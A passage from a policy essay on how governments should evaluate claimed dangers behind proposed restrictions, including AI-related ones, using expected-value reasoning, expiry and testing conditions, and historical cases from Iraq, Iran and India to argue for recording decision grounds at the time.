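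An expiry date is most useful if the claimant also agrees to a test before that date. Suppose the government thinks there is a 30% chance that the danger is real. The restriction imposes a burden of 2 units over the whole period and would prevent 5 units of harm if the danger is real, so the government should accept it only if that chance is above 40%. Accepting for the whole period would lose the government 0.5 units on average. Now suppose the claimant will allow a decisive test if the government accepts the restriction for the first tenth of the period. This trial would lose 0.05 units on average, but there is a 30% chance that the test would confirm the danger. The government would then keep the restriction for a net benefit of 2.7 units over the remaining time, so the test adds 0.81 units on average. The government should therefore accept the trial, even though it should refuse the restriction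 for the whole period. Real tests are seldom decisive, so the true gain would be smaller.

Conditions for lifting a restriction protect nobody if the power that claimed the risk can block the lifting. The embargo on Iraqi oil was supposed to end once the Security Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed, but in 1997 US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said that sanctions should stay even if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. This gave Iraq less reason to cooperate. A restriction that expires unless outside testers confirm the danger avoids this problem.

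Weaker states have rarely won equal limits from a great power. In 2006 Hans Blix suggested that the United States promise not to attack Iran if Iran gave up enrichment, but Washington made no such promise. A great power's promise to limit its own AI models would also need checking. When Iran pledged in 2026 not to build a bomb, IAEA head Rafael Grossi said that "intentions are not enough" (Al-Monitor, *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification*, 2026).

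Reversible measures protect both sides. Iran could restart its centrifuges when its talks with the Europeans failed, and the UN sanctions suspended by the 2015 deal came back in 2025. An AI restriction may be harder to reverse than it looks. A country that goes without advanced chips for two years can buy them later, but its best engineers may have moved abroad by then.

### Writing down the reasons on the day

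When a government accepts a false claim, the damage is usually visible, as it was after Britain joined the invasion of Iraq. Rejecting a true claim looks just as bad if the danger arrives, as French intelligence found when Russia invaded Ukraine. Correct decisions attract less notice, and people soon forget false alarms that their government ignored.

A sensible decision can also turn out badly. If a government refuses a restriction because it puts the probability that the danger is real at 0.30 and its threshold for accepting is 0.40, the danger should prove real in about three out of ten such cases. Unless the government recorded both numbers at the time, nobody can tell later whether it was careless or unlucky.

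A government can go to war with little record of the grounds for a key judgment, as Britain did in March 2003. On 14 March the attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, asked for confirmation that Tony Blair believed Iraq had committed further breaches of its obligations, because the legal case for war depended on it. Blair's office replied the next day that this was his "unequivocal view" and repeated the wording of the UN resolution. Blair had not asked for advice on the evidence, and the Iraq Inquiry could not establish what grounds he had relied on.

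A public explanation is better than none, but it may leave out any pressure from the claimant. India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, explained the 2006 vote to parliament in his *Statement regarding India's vote on the Iran Nuclear Issue*, and assured members that the vote did not weaken India's friendship with Iran. A year later, Rademaker's remark about coercion made Indians doubt the official reasons. A government can be franker in a confidential note. The note should give the probability of each part of the claim and the sources behind it, with separate estimates of the harm, the measure's effectiveness and its cost. It should also record what the claimant offered or threatened, and what new evidence would change the decision. A government that has to keep the note secret can publish a hash of it, as Anthropic did with its unpublished software flaws, and prove years later that the note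 has not been changed.
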